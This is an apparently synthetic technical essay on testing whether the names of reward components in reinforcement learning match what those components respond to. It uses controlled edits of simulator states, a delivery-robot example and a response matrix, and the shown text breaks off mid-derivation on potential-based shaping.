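# Testing whether reward component labels are faithful by editing simulator states

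## What a labelled reward component is and when its label is faithful

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring in a high total of a numerical score, the reward. Designers often build the reward by adding up several named terms, such as "collision", "energy" and "progress". Engineers and users then read the names as explanations, for example that a robot took the long corridor because its collision term was better there. Such an explanation is accurate only if the name describes what the term responds to. A term named "collision" may respond to the nearness of any obstacle, or to the colour of the walls where collisions occurred in the training data. A simulator lets one check this fairly directly by changing a single property of the simulated world, holding the rest fixed, and seeing which terms change.

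### Rewards that are sums

A delivery robot carries parcels through a warehouse. The state $s$ of the warehouse at any moment includes the positions of the robot, the shelves and the people, as well as the robot's speed and battery charge. The robot takes an action $a$, which is a motor command, and the physics of the warehouse (or of the simulator) produces the next state $s'$. The triple $(s, a, s')$ is a transition, and the reward function $R$ assigns a number to it. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of future rewards, with a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

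In the additive form, the reward is a sum:

$$R(s,a,s') = \sum_i R_i(s,a,s')$$

Each $R_i$ is a reward component, and its name is the component label. Suppose the robot's reward has a "collision" component, which is −1 on any transition in which the robot hits something and 0 otherwise, and an "energy" component, which is minus the charge that the motors draw. (A complete reward would also include a bonus for delivered parcels, because without one the best policy is to stay parked.) If the robot clips a shelf and draws 0.2 units of charge in one step, the components are −1 and −0.2, and an ordinary learning algorithm receives only their sum, −1.2.

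Much existing reward code is already written as a sum of components. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) splits the rewards of eight standard control tasks without altering the tasks, because the original programmers had written the rewards as sums. In Lunar Lander, where a program must land a spacecraft on a pad, the components include a bonus for landing, penalties for crashing and for firing the engines, and smaller terms for angle, position, velocity and leg contact. A sum can still express nonlinear rewards, because each component can be any nonlinear function of the state. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more general form, in which the total can be a function of the components other than their sum. Labels are harder to interpret in this form. For example, if the total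 is progress multiplied by smoothness, it can't be separated into an amount of reward for each.

### Where the names come from

Some reward components are lines of code. The *collision_reward* function in OmniGibson, a robot simulator, subtracts 0.1 by default if the robot touched anything during the last step other than the floor or, unless the user changes a setting, its own body. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) defines each component as an indicator that equals 1 when a stated property holds and 0 when it does not. For a flying robot looking for a landing site, the properties include flat ground and distance from crowds. Anyone can read the condition behind the name in code like this, but nothing in the software ensures that the name fits it. Names can also be added after the code is written. *TalkToAgent* (2025)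 prompts a language model to split finished reward code into components and return a list of short names for them, so the labels are the model's interpretation of code someone else wrote.

Other components are outputs of a neural network trained on values of that component. In *BADGR*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) let a small wheeled robot drive at random, computed from its sensors whether a collision had occurred at each time step, and trained a network to predict those events from a camera image and a planned sequence of actions. The user then writes a reward in terms of the predicted events, so strictly speaking the network's "collision" output is a forecast that feeds a reward term. For the name to describe the network's behaviour, the rule that produced the training values must match the name, and the network's outputs must match those values. Either condition can fail while the other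 holds.

A network can also have several outputs and train only their sum to match the total reward, so nobody ever supplies the parts. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) adds the criteria that an agent (the learning program) should be able to obtain each part independently of the others, and that no part should be trivial. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also looks for hidden channels within the total reward. Someone has to inspect the outputs afterwards and name them. The total alone doesn't determine the individual outputs, because if $R_1$ and $R_2$ add up to the right total, so do $R_1 + g$ and $R_2 - g$ for any function $g$. For the delivery robot, $g$ could shift half of the collision penalty into the output that somebody later names "energy" without changing the training error. A criterion such as independence narrows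 down $g$, but it doesn't refer to collisions or charge.

### Reward now and reward later

The bars and charts in published explanations mostly show something other than $R_i$. They show value components. A value component is the expected discounted future sum of one reward component under a given policy:

$$Q_i^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \pi\Big]$$

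Expectations add, so the value components sum to the total value of the action just as the reward components sum to the reward.

Value components are displayed because they can explain a choice that the immediate reward components cannot. Suppose the robot reaches a fork where neither turn causes a collision on this step. The collision reward component is 0 for both turns, but if the left corridor is crowded, the collision value component might be −0.3 for left and −0.02 for right. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) therefore explain a preference for one action over another by subtracting one action's value components from the other's and drawing one bar per label. This has become the usual approach. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts ten works that explain an action by its expected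 reward, and eight of them rely on reward decomposition. A recent example outside robotics, *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026), values football players' actions by the expected future accumulation of named tactical features.

Value components are more complicated because they depend on a policy and on the algorithm that estimates them. One popular method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), updates each component as though the agent would, from the next step on, do whatever is best for that component alone. For the delivery robot, the "energy" value would then assume that the robot parks, and the "delivery" value would assume that it races to the drop-off point. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that the resulting values do not describe the policy the agent follows. They instead pick the single action with the best total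 value and use it to update every component. They prove that this converges to the correct component values for the optimal policy when a table stores all the values.

A "collision" bar can therefore mislead even when the reward component beneath it is correct. An algorithm can also correctly forecast the future sum of a component that has the wrong name. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use "faithful" in a different sense. They call reward decomposition faithful to the agent's decision model because the agent learns the component values in training and chooses its actions by their sum. That may be true, although their agents use HRA, so the objection above applies to them too. But a number labelled "collision" can determine every decision a robot makes and still have nothing to do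 with collisions. Testing the reward component itself avoids the complication of forecasting future rewards, since the component maps a single transition to a number without involving a policy.

### What people infer from the names

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested such bars on 124 people with no training in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four quadrants of the map at each of 14 decision points. The bars showed value components for six reward types: damage to enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities, and the destruction of each. One group saw only the game and the score. A second group also saw the bars, a third also saw saliency maps (pictures that highlight the parts of the input to which the network is most sensitive), and a fourth saw both. Participants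 predicted each attack and, at the end, wrote a description of how the agent worked, which the researchers scored against a rubric.

People who saw bars, with or without maps, scored higher than people who did not (p = .0123). The same comparison for maps was not significant (p = .0858). Only the group that saw both bars and maps scored significantly higher than the group that saw no explanation (p = .005). Predictions did not improve over the session in any group.

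The most telling result concerns a fault in the agent, which appeared never to attack friendly units if it had another option. Its bars for friendly damage were still strongly negative, even for many attacks on enemies, because the training algorithm had estimated the value of the exploring policy, which occasionally attacked friends at random. Eight participants noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars. One wrote that the AI "appears to be afraid of what might happen". These participants trusted the names on the bars and inferred a motive from them. Their reasoning was useful because the names were right, as the reward types came directly from the game's scoring rules. No group saw a bar with a wrong name, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would have noticed one. It seems unlikely, because they had little else to check the names against.

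Septon and colleagues later ran two online studies, one using a driving task and the other Pacman, with 127 and 159 participants respectively after screening. Bars helped people rank an agent's priorities in both studies. However, participants were asked which named component the agent put first, and the bars carried the same names, and the researchers suspect that the bars suited the task too well. The names were again correct throughout. Evidence of any kind from users is fairly scarce, as Saulières found user studies in only 55 of 238 works on explainable reinforcement learning.

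### Deciding what "collision" means

We have to say what a label refers to before we can test it. Suppose the delivery robot passes a shelf with two centimetres to spare, then brushes against a plastic curtain, then stands still with its wheels on the floor. The number of collisions depends on whether "collision" includes near misses, light contact, and contact with the floor.

Under the OmniGibson rule, only the curtain counts as a collision, and it gets the same penalty as a full-speed crash because the function checks for contact and ignores force. Kahn and colleagues used two rules. In urban settings, their robot recorded a collision when its laser scanner measured an obstacle close by, so the shelf might well count although nothing touched it. Off-road, the robot recorded a collision when its motion sensor registered a sudden drop in movement, so a soft curtain would probably not count.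 Isaac Sim's *Contact Sensor* documentation describes a sensor that by default reports the total contact force on a body, and a user who wants the force from particular objects has to filter for them. A threshold on the unfiltered reading from a wheel could register contact with the floor as a collision, even when the robot is parked.

None of these rules is wrong in itself, but they pick out different factors. A factor is a property of the state, the action or the next state that has a written, computable definition. For the delivery robot, a collision could be defined as a force of more than 5 newtons between the robot and any object other than the floor at some point during the transition. The near miss is not a collision under this definition, so a component that reacts to it has a fault. If there were no written definition, the tester and the programmer would have no agreed way to decide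 whether the near miss counts.

### Two requirements, and a red wall

A label is faithful if its component responds to the named factor as intended, and responds to other factors only as the intended component would. Both conditions are necessary. A component stuck at zero never responds to irrelevant factors, but it doesn't respond to the named factor either. A component labelled "collision" that drops to −1 for every collision and every near miss detects all the collisions, but its label will lead readers to mistake near misses for collisions.

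The second half allows a component to respond to some factors besides its own. When the robot pushes against a shelf, its motors draw more charge, so "energy" should change too. If the designer meant the collision penalty to grow with impact speed, "collision" should respond to speed, at least during impacts. Neither component should respond to wall colour.

A label is also faithful only relative to a stated set of states. Kahn and colleagues' laser rule was good enough in town, where objects close to the robot are generally solid. Off-road, the same rule counted grass as an obstacle, so they switched to the motion sensor there.

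It is tempting to skip all this for a learned component and simply measure its accuracy on held-out data, that is, on recorded transitions kept back from training. Suppose the warehouse has one tight loading bay whose end wall is red. In the recordings, every collision is an overshoot into that wall, and the robot never comes within half a metre of the wall without hitting it. Compare a true collision detector with a network that has merely learned to detect the red wall, on 10,000 held-out transitions:

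| Collision? | Red wall within half a metre? | Held-out transitions | Collision detector | Red-wall detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 200 | −1 | −1 |
| no | no | 9,800 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Both detectors are right on all 10,000 transitions. More data from the same warehouse will not distinguish them, because the two rows in which they differ stay empty. Even if 20 of the 9,800 collision-free transitions had taken place beside the red wall, the red-wall detector would still score 99.8%, and most people would accept it as a good collision detector. Hand-written code has no training data, so it cannot pick up the colour of a wall in this way, although it has other faults.

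A transition from one of the empty rows would distinguish the two detectors, and a simulator can produce such transitions on demand. If we repaint the wall grey and leave the impact unchanged, the red-wall detector outputs 0 even though the robot has crashed. If we place the robot at rest close to the red wall without touching it, the detector outputs −1 even though there is no collision.

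## How to edit a simulator state so that one factor changes

To turn the red loading-bay wall grey, a tester can change its colour in the simulator state and let the renderer draw a grey wall. The tester can also leave the state alone and recolour the red pixels in the finished image. The state records the wall's colour along with the position and velocity of everything in the warehouse. The renderer draws a camera image from the state, and a learned "collision" component turns that image into a number. A hand-written component reads the state directly instead of the image.

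Editing the simulator state affects everything computed from it, so it tests how the component responds to a property of the simulated world, which is what the label describes. Editing the image tests only how the network responds to pixels. It can't affect a hand-written component, and changing a red wall to grey may leave its red reflection on the floor. After testing with state edits, we can use pixel edits to find the part of the image that produced a wrong output. If the robot plans its route with the component's outputs, we can also force "collision" to 0 and see whether the robot turns the other way. This measures how much the plan depends on that output, but it doesn't show what the component detects.

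### Three kinds of edit

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) sorts edits by which of three things they change: the pixels, the game state, and the "semantic concepts", meaning what a person would say about the scene, such as "the robot has hit the wall".

A distortion changes only the pixels, for example by adding speckle to the delivery robot's camera image. A semantics-preserving edit changes the simulator state, and the pixels with it, but keeps the concepts of interest. For example, if we mirror the whole warehouse left to right, the robot still hits the end wall just as hard. Repainting the wall in the simulator is also semantics-preserving if the concept of interest is collision.

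A fat-hand edit is meant to change one factor but also changes others that matter. Suppose we remove a collision by moving the robot two metres back from a red wall. A detector for collisions and a detector for red walls within half a metre would both go from −1 to 0, so the edit doesn't show which one we are testing.

An edit's class depends on which concepts one considers. For example, mirroring the warehouse preserves "collision" but not "obstacle on the left". A label test most needs an edit that changes the named factor and leaves the other relevant factors alone, and none of the three names quite fits this edit. In the vocabulary of Atrey and colleagues, it should preserve every concept except one.

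### What happened when researchers edited the game behind a saliency map

Atrey and colleagues examined claims based on saliency maps. A common way to make such a map is to blur or mask part of the image and measure how much the network's output changes. This distorts the image, whereas the claims are usually about objects and strategies in the game. From 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map, the researchers collected 46 claims, found in 11 of the papers. All 46 treated the bright regions as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only 3 had further experimental support, one from extra runs of the game and two from edits. In one of the edits, the experimenters added a pellet next to a familiar route in Ms. Pac-Man, and the agent did not eat it.

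The researchers then trained agents on two Atari games and edited the games' states. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out rows of bricks. Clearing a whole column opens a tunnel, and a ball sent through it can hit many bricks from above. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, so people have concluded that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If they do, sliding the whole pattern of bricks sideways should move the highlight with the tunnel and leave it about as bright. Instead, the tunnel's salience depended heavily on its position, falling when the bricks moved left and rising when they moved right. The paddle was on the right, so the researchers also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the pattern still wasn't symmetric.

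In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues edited the score in four ways. They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number between 1 and 200 at similar intervals, froze it at a number no higher than 200, or started it at 3,000 and reduced it by up to 20 per step. They averaged the results over 50 samples of the first 1,000 steps. Every edit changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to what it was without the edit. For one type of map, the correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. The researchers call these correlations insignificant for all but one edit, but the p-values in their appendix are below 0.001 for three of the four, so the relationship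 is better described as weak than as absent.

Their last experiment tested whether enemies in Amidar become more salient as they get closer. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the correlation between distance and saliency was between −0.298 and 0.119 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation was between −0.063 and 0.039, and no p-value was below 0.47. For one enemy, the correlation shrank from −0.275 in ordinary play to −0.028 under the edits, but the slope hardly changed (−0.008 and −0.011). The correlation may therefore have shrunk because the edited data were noisier, not because the original correlation was a coincidence.

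These experiments tested policies and saliency maps, not rewards. The paper mentions reward decomposition as another way to explain agents but does not test it. The method should work better on reward components, because a written definition of "collision" determines what the component should output after each edit, while nobody can say exactly how bright a tunnel should be in a saliency map.

### Software that allows such edits

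The Atari experiments depended on software that lets the tester change the state. The standard Atari benchmark runs the original game files in an emulator, and those files have no labels showing which numbers represent the ball. *TOYBOX* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) reimplements Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders from scratch. Each game has a Config, which holds settings that normally stay fixed for an episode, and a State, which holds whatever can change between frames. The tester can pause a game at any point, export the state, modify it, and resume play from the modified version. For one Breakout test, the researchers launched the ball at 72 angles, 5 degrees apart.

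However, the simulator can undo an edit. The enemies in Toybox's standard Amidar follow a lookup table of positions, so if the tester moves an enemy, it jumps back to its route on the next step. To test whether agents avoid enemies, Tosch and colleagues had to replace the movement rule. The warehouse would have the same problem if a script rewrote the shelf positions on every step.

Newer software makes more of the state editable. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds et al., 2026) rebuilds more than 45 Atari games so that each step is a function from a state and an action to the next state, the observation and the reward. A tester can change values in the state between steps, and the renderer draws the frame from the changed values. The state includes the random seed, so copying the state also copies the randomness. An earlier tool, HackAtari, can edit only what the original game stores in memory.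 In Kangaroo, the ladder positions are not in memory, but JAXtari can change them. Delfosse and colleagues use the edits to test whether trained agents still play well, so their results concern policies too.

*Parameter Estimation using Reinforcement Learning Causal Curiosity* (2025) uses the robot simulator CausalWorld to vary gravity and the mass, size and two kinds of friction of a cube that a robot handles. Gravity also acts on the robot, so it is a poor choice for an edit meant to affect only the cube. *WasserMan* (2026), a benchmark for underwater robots, changes one factor at a time, such as contact friction or motor delay, from the same starting conditions. It reads the values back from the simulator to confirm that each edit took effect. When it moves a valve, it also moves the valve's supporting structure, because a valve floating in open water would be a second, unwanted change.

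*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) probably has the largest set of paired edits, with 8,000 pairs of robot-arm runs. Both runs in a pair start from the same state with the same random seed and repeat the same actions until one run is changed, for example by shifting the camera, changing the lighting, moving the target or adding an obstacle. Across fourteen policies, these changes lowered the success rate by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. The paper uses the pairs to evaluate policies, but someone could use the same design to test reward component labels by logging each component in both runs.

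### One edit from start to finish

Suppose the delivery robot is 2 centimetres from the red wall and driving towards it at 0.5 metres per second. One simulation step lasts a tenth of a second, enough to travel 5 centimetres, so the robot hits the wall. This transition is the base state. To remove the collision but keep the red wall close, we move the wall back by 10 centimetres. The robot then ends the step 7 centimetres short of it.

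We start by saving the base state, including the positions and velocities, the state of the random-number generator, and anything outside the physics engine that the reward code reads. This last item is easy to miss. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the success checks in one robot benchmark read the commanded gripper opening, which is not part of the physics. It also found that PhysX, a widely used physics engine, can't restore a saved state exactly once objects are touching. The restored runs drifted from the originals by millimetres to centimetres. A wheeled robot always touches the floor, and our example starts with a gap of 2 centimetres, so this drift could decide whether there is a collision. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by rebuilding the scene from its seed and replaying the recorded motor commands from the start, which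 reproduces the original run bit for bit. We could do the same and make our edit when the replay reaches the chosen moment.

Next we write the wall's new position and read it back. Movable objects, unlike walls, also have a velocity. If we move a sliding box without setting its velocity, it will keep sliding from its new place.

We then have to recompute the contacts and forces, because the stored contacts still describe the scene before the edit. The engine calculates both from the objects' positions and motions, so we don't set them by hand. Some engines can do this without advancing the simulation, while others have to take a step. In our example, we apply the robot's original motor command for one step to get the edited next state.

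Contacts need a separate check because the physics engine can report them between objects that aren't touching. In the benchmark RoboTwin 2.0, Zhou and colleagues traced many failures to such false contacts in the engine PhysX. While a robot was placing a can in a basket, PhysX typically reported an overlap of 21.5 millimetres between the can and the basket wall, although the two were typically 15 millimetres apart in the cases they traced. PhysX pushes overlapping objects apart within a single step, so the can flew out. When the researchers placed the can by hand at 300 resting positions in the basket, PhysX threw it out in 91% of them with the benchmark's settings, while another engine, MuJoCo, did so in 5% with its default settings. A "collision" component that read a false contact would output −1 without a collision, and the tester might blame the label for a fault in the engine. The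 cause was a threshold in an older version of PhysX, and using the threshold from a newer version removed all 20 of the false contacts that the researchers rechecked. Careless edits also create real overlaps, for example if we move the wall 10 centimetres towards the robot instead of away from it.

For a learned component, we also have to rebuild the input images. Many networks take the last few frames together, because a single frame doesn't show motion. If we redraw only the latest frame, the wall jumps backwards between frames, and any change in the network's output may be a reaction to that jump. We should therefore redraw every frame in the stack with the wall in its new place. If we had moved the robot instead, it would be simpler to make the edit a few steps earlier and let the simulator produce the frames. Networks with a memory of the whole episode are even harder to handle, and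 Atrey and colleagues expect repeated edits to work badly on them.

Now we evaluate all the components on the edited transition, since all their labels are under test. We also compute the factors from their written definitions to confirm that the contact force has dropped below 5 newtons and that the wall is still red and within half a metre. A true collision detector goes from −1 to 0, and the red-wall detector stays at −1. The "energy" component may also change without its label being wrong. Finally, we restore the base state and evaluate it again. If the outputs differ from the original ones, something did not return to its old value, and we can't trust the comparison.

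### Swapping objects

Swapping an object often isolates one factor better than moving objects does, because the tester can choose a replacement that differs in one property. *WasserMan* and LIBERO-MAX mostly change scenes, but *T2-z* (2026), which is about networks that predict what a robot's camera will show next, has several examples with objects. In one, a moving object strikes a red object whose mass varies between scenes. In another, the robot pushes the same block while the tabletop's friction varies, and the background varies as a purely visual change. Each swap serves as a control for the others when testing a reward component. The table shows three swaps for the delivery robot, which drives into the object in each case.

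| Swap | Stays the same | Changes | Output of a faithful "collision" component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wall for a grey wall | shape, position, solidity | colour | stays at −1 |
| Empty carton for an identical-looking carton full of tiles | appearance, shape | mass | goes from 0 to −1 if the force now exceeds 5 newtons |
| Solid box for a box that the robot passes through | appearance, position | contact | goes from −1 to 0 |

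In most physics engines, the user can create the box in the last row by switching off its contacts while still drawing it.

We can learn more by combining the swaps and driving the robot at four walls: a solid red one, a solid grey one, a red one it can pass through, and a grey one it can pass through. These cover every combination of collision and red wall, including two that never occurred in the warehouse recordings. A true collision detector outputs −1, −1, 0 and 0, while the red-wall detector outputs −1, 0, −1 and 0. Four short simulations therefore distinguish two components whose outputs matched on 10,000 held-out transitions.

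The two cartons look identical until the robot touches one, so a network that receives only an image from before the impact has to give the same output for both, however it is trained. It needs later frames, in which the heavy carton slows the robot more. A failure on this swap may therefore mean that the component lacks the necessary input, not that it responds to the wrong thing, though the label is wrong in either case. The replacement should also keep the original's collision shape (the simplified outline that the engine uses to detect contact), or the swap will change more than the tester intended. Some properties can't be changed separately. In *PhysResponse* (2026), for example, changing a rolling object's speed also changes how fast it spins.

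### When the random numbers have to match

The term "counterfactual", which researchers often use for an edited state, has a stricter meaning in the theory of causation. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) illustrates it with two questions about a car. "What if I brake hard, will my vehicle avoid an accident?" concerns the effect of an intervention. "Was it the hard brake that prevented the accident?" is counterfactual because it concerns one particular occasion on which we already know what happened.

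The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines a counterfactual in three steps. Abduction adjusts the random influences to fit what actually happened. Action sets the chosen variable to its new value. Prediction works out the result using the adjusted random influences.

For a reward component, the distinction often disappears. If the component is a fixed function and we write both the state and the next state ourselves, no randomness is left to adjust, so the function's output for the edited transition is the answer to both questions. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) makes a related point about image models, where the three steps reduce to a single function once all the relevant causes are known. The distinction can remain if a network adds random noise to its own calculations or if the reward itself depends on chance. In an example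 from Bareinboim and colleagues, a shop's daily profit depends on random price changes as well as on its stock and orders.

The distinction returns when we step the simulator onward, as we did after moving the wall. The next state then depends on random numbers $u$, for example those that decide where the people in the warehouse walk. We can write it as $s' = f(s, a, u)$, where $f$ is the simulator. If $\tilde{s}$ is the edited state, the comparison we want is

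$$R_i\big(\tilde{s},\, a,\, f(\tilde{s}, a, u)\big) - R_i\big(s,\, a,\, f(s, a, u)\big)$$

with the same action $a$ and the same $u$ on both sides.

Suppose a passer-by has a 10% chance of bumping into the robot on each step, and we repaint a distant wall to see whether a perfect collision detector ignores the colour. If the original and repainted runs use different random numbers, the detector's outputs will differ in 18% of pairs (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), because somebody bumps into the robot in only one of the runs. If the runs share random numbers, the outputs never differ. Averaging over many runs with different seeds would also give the right answer. *WhatIf* (2026) describes the same benefit of sharing random numbers in a method that compares policies, and notes that the method depends on a correct simulator.

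A simulator also lets us skip the hardest step, abduction, because we have saved the seed. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) deals with video of real traffic, where a model has to infer the state of the world from what the other cars went on to do. We still need to check that the seed produces the same random numbers for everyone else after the edit. If we add a person to the warehouse, the simulator may draw one more random number per step, which shifts the numbers the others receive. Giving each person a separate stream of random numbers avoids this.

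A test of a reward component should also keep the original action after the edit. If the policy chooses again, it might brake because the wall is now grey, and the "collision" output would change for a reason unrelated to the component. Zhang and colleagues let the policy respond after the change because they wanted to measure its response.

### Generated images and impossible inputs

Sometimes there is no state to edit, such as when a component was trained on video from a real warehouse. A neural network can generate the edited image instead. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) did this for Atari agents in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. They trained one network to compress a frame into 16 numbers that carry as little information as possible about the agent's choice of action, and a second to redraw the frame from those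 numbers and the agent's action probabilities. To explain a choice, they searched for a small change in the agent's internal representation that would make the agent prefer a different action, and had the second network draw the corresponding frame.

Thirty people rated how real the images looked on a scale from 1 to 6. Frames from the actual game averaged 4.97, generated frames 4.00, and frames from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93. The difference between real and generated frames was not statistically significant, but with only thirty raters and a gap of almost one point, this is weak evidence that the two look alike. In a second study, people tried to tell which of two Space Invaders agents was faulty because its input left out its own ship. After watching only videos, 17 of 30 people (57%) chose correctly, and after seeing the generated images, 27 of 30 (90%) did. A separate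 group of 30 saw the most similar real frames from a store of 25 million instead, and their score fell from 63% to 47%. The closest real frame was often not very similar, so generating the desired frame works better than searching even a huge archive.

These results also concern policies. Olson and colleagues chose a new action and used a generator to find a change that would produce it, whereas a label test starts with a chosen change and observes the output. Their method could still be worth trying on a reward component. We could have the generator find the smallest change to an image that takes "collision" from 0 to −1, then check whether the result shows a collision. If the only change is that a wall is now red, we have found a fault that we might not have thought to test for.

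A generated image may not match any possible simulator state. One image that Olson and colleagues generated for the game Seaquest shows two submarines, although the player only ever has one and the training data never contained two. Their generator also drew only the current frame, while the agent takes four frames as input. Without a matching state, nobody can compute the factors to check what else has changed.

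Critics similarly object to artificial edits in general, arguing that impossible inputs reveal little because a network trained on ordinary inputs may respond arbitrarily to strange ones. Atrey and colleagues raise this objection to masking and blurring pixels, which is one reason they edit the state instead. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that explanations based on unrealistic changes waste people's time and erode their trust.

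The objection is sound, but it applies to some edits more than others. A grey wall is ordinary, so a component that misses a crash into one has a fault that could soon matter in practice. A robot can't drive through a wall, so if a learned component outputs −1 in a state where the robot does, that is weaker evidence against the component. Moving the wall back to create a near miss tests much the same thing in a realistic scene. The objection matters little for hand-written code, which applies the same rule to every state.

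Testers can also discard bad edits before looking at any outputs. Zhang and colleagues checked that relocated objects had support, stayed within the workspace, remained visible and did not collide, and they replaced the cases that failed. They chose their cases without looking at how the policies performed. Testers of reward components should do the same, because it is tempting to call an edit unrealistic only after the component has done badly on it. An edit can pass all these checks and still produce a state that no policy would reach.

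## Measuring on-target and off-target response

Repainting a wall can reveal a bad label, but a reward usually has several components, and a simulator has many factors we can edit. We can record the results in a table with a row for each component and a column for each edit. Each entry is the average change in that component's output when we make that edit.

### The response matrix

Let $\tau_n$ be the $n$-th of $N$ base transitions, and let $\tau_n^{(j)}$ be the same transition after edit $j$. The entry for component $i$ in the response matrix is

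$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[R_i\big(\tau_n^{(j)}\big) - R_i\big(\tau_n\big)\Big]$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the reference component over a fixed set of transitions. A reference component is a trusted computation of what the component should output, usually from the simulator's full state. For "collision", it could be a few lines of code that read the contact forces and return −1 above 5 newtons and 0 otherwise. A delivery robot in a real warehouse can't run that code because it has a camera and no access to the simulator's forces, so its engineers train a network instead. For a hand-written component, the reference can be a second program that someone else writes from the same definition.

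Dividing by $\sigma_i$ puts components with different units on one scale, but $\sigma_i$ depends on the transitions used to compute it. In the red-wall example, only 2% of the 10,000 held-out transitions were collisions, so the standard deviation is 0.14 and a drop from 0 to −1 becomes an entry of −7.1. If half of the transitions were collisions, the standard deviation would be 0.5 and the same drop would become −2. Testers should choose the set of transitions in advance and report it.

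The entry for the component's own factor is its on-target response, and the other entries in the row are its off-target sensitivities. A simple summary of the row is the off-target share:

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{\sum_{j \neq t(i)} |M_{ij}|}{\sum_{j} |M_{ij}|}$$

where $t(i)$ is the edit that changes the factor named in the label. A share of 0 means that the component responded only to its own factor.

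### Why a perfect component can have off-target entries

The off-target share is misleading when physics links one factor to another. In the invented example below, edit A puts an obstacle in contact with the robot while the motor torque stays fixed, edit B raises the torque on a clear floor, and edit C recolours a box. This time the "energy" component is a penalty on torque times wheel speed. Edit A is on-target for "collision", and edit B is on-target for "energy".

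| | A: obstacle in contact | B: more torque | C: box recoloured | Off-target share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Collision" component | −1.8 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 0.36 |
| "Collision" reference | −2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Energy" component | +0.6 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.29 |
| "Energy" reference | +0.5 | −1.6 | 0 | 0.24 |

The "energy" and "collision" components have similar off-target shares, but only "collision" has a serious fault. Under edit A, the obstacle slows the wheels, which lowers torque times wheel speed and shrinks the energy penalty. Even a perfect "energy" component would therefore rise by 0.5 and have an off-target share of 0.24. The "collision" component drops by 0.9 when a box changes colour, and no similar effect justifies that drop.

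Comparing each entry with the reference component's own matrix $M^{*}$ separates the two cases. The total off-target error is

$$\sum_{j \neq t(i)} \big|M_{ij} - M^{*}_{ij}\big|$$

For "collision" this is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0, and for "energy" it is |0.6 − 0.5| + 0 = 0.1. Both components have small on-target errors (0.2 and 0.1), so testing each one only on its own factor would have missed the problem with colour.

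The reference has to follow the written definition closely. When "energy" meant minus the charge drawn by the motors, we expected a robot pushing against a shelf to have a lower "energy" reward. If "energy" instead means minus torque times wheel speed, and torque is held fixed, we expect a higher one.

### What cancels in the subtraction

If the component outputs $R_i + c$ for some constant $c$, the constant appears both before and after the edit, so it cancels. This is usually convenient, but the constant can matter. If an episode ends when the robot crashes, a "collision" component with an extra 0.5 on every step also rewards the robot for staying in operation. No edit of the kind described here would show this, but reading the raw outputs on a few collision-free transitions would.

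A scale error changes the measured responses. If the component outputs $kR_i$, its whole row is multiplied by $k$, so a collision detector with half the intended penalty has a response of −1.0 under edit A instead of −2.0. Its off-target share remains 0, because $k$ cancels in the ratio. Dividing by the component's own standard deviation instead of the reference's would also hide the error. Whether the error counts as a fault in the label depends on how people use the label. The component still detects collisions, but anyone comparing its size with that of "energy" will underestimate how much collisions were meant to matter.

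Potential-based shaping is harder to deal with. Programmers often speed up learning by choosing a function $\Phi$, the potential, that gives every state a number, and adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward. In the discounted sum over an episode, each term cancels part of the next:

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

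(This assumes that the episode never ends and $\Phi$ is bounded, or that $\Phi$ is 0 at the end.) The total depends only on the starting state, so the shaping doesn't change which policy is best. It does change individual rewards, and the edit changes the shaping term by

$$\gamma\big[\Phi(\tilde{s}') - \Phi(s')\big] - \big[\Phi(\tilde{s}) - \Phi(s)\big]$$

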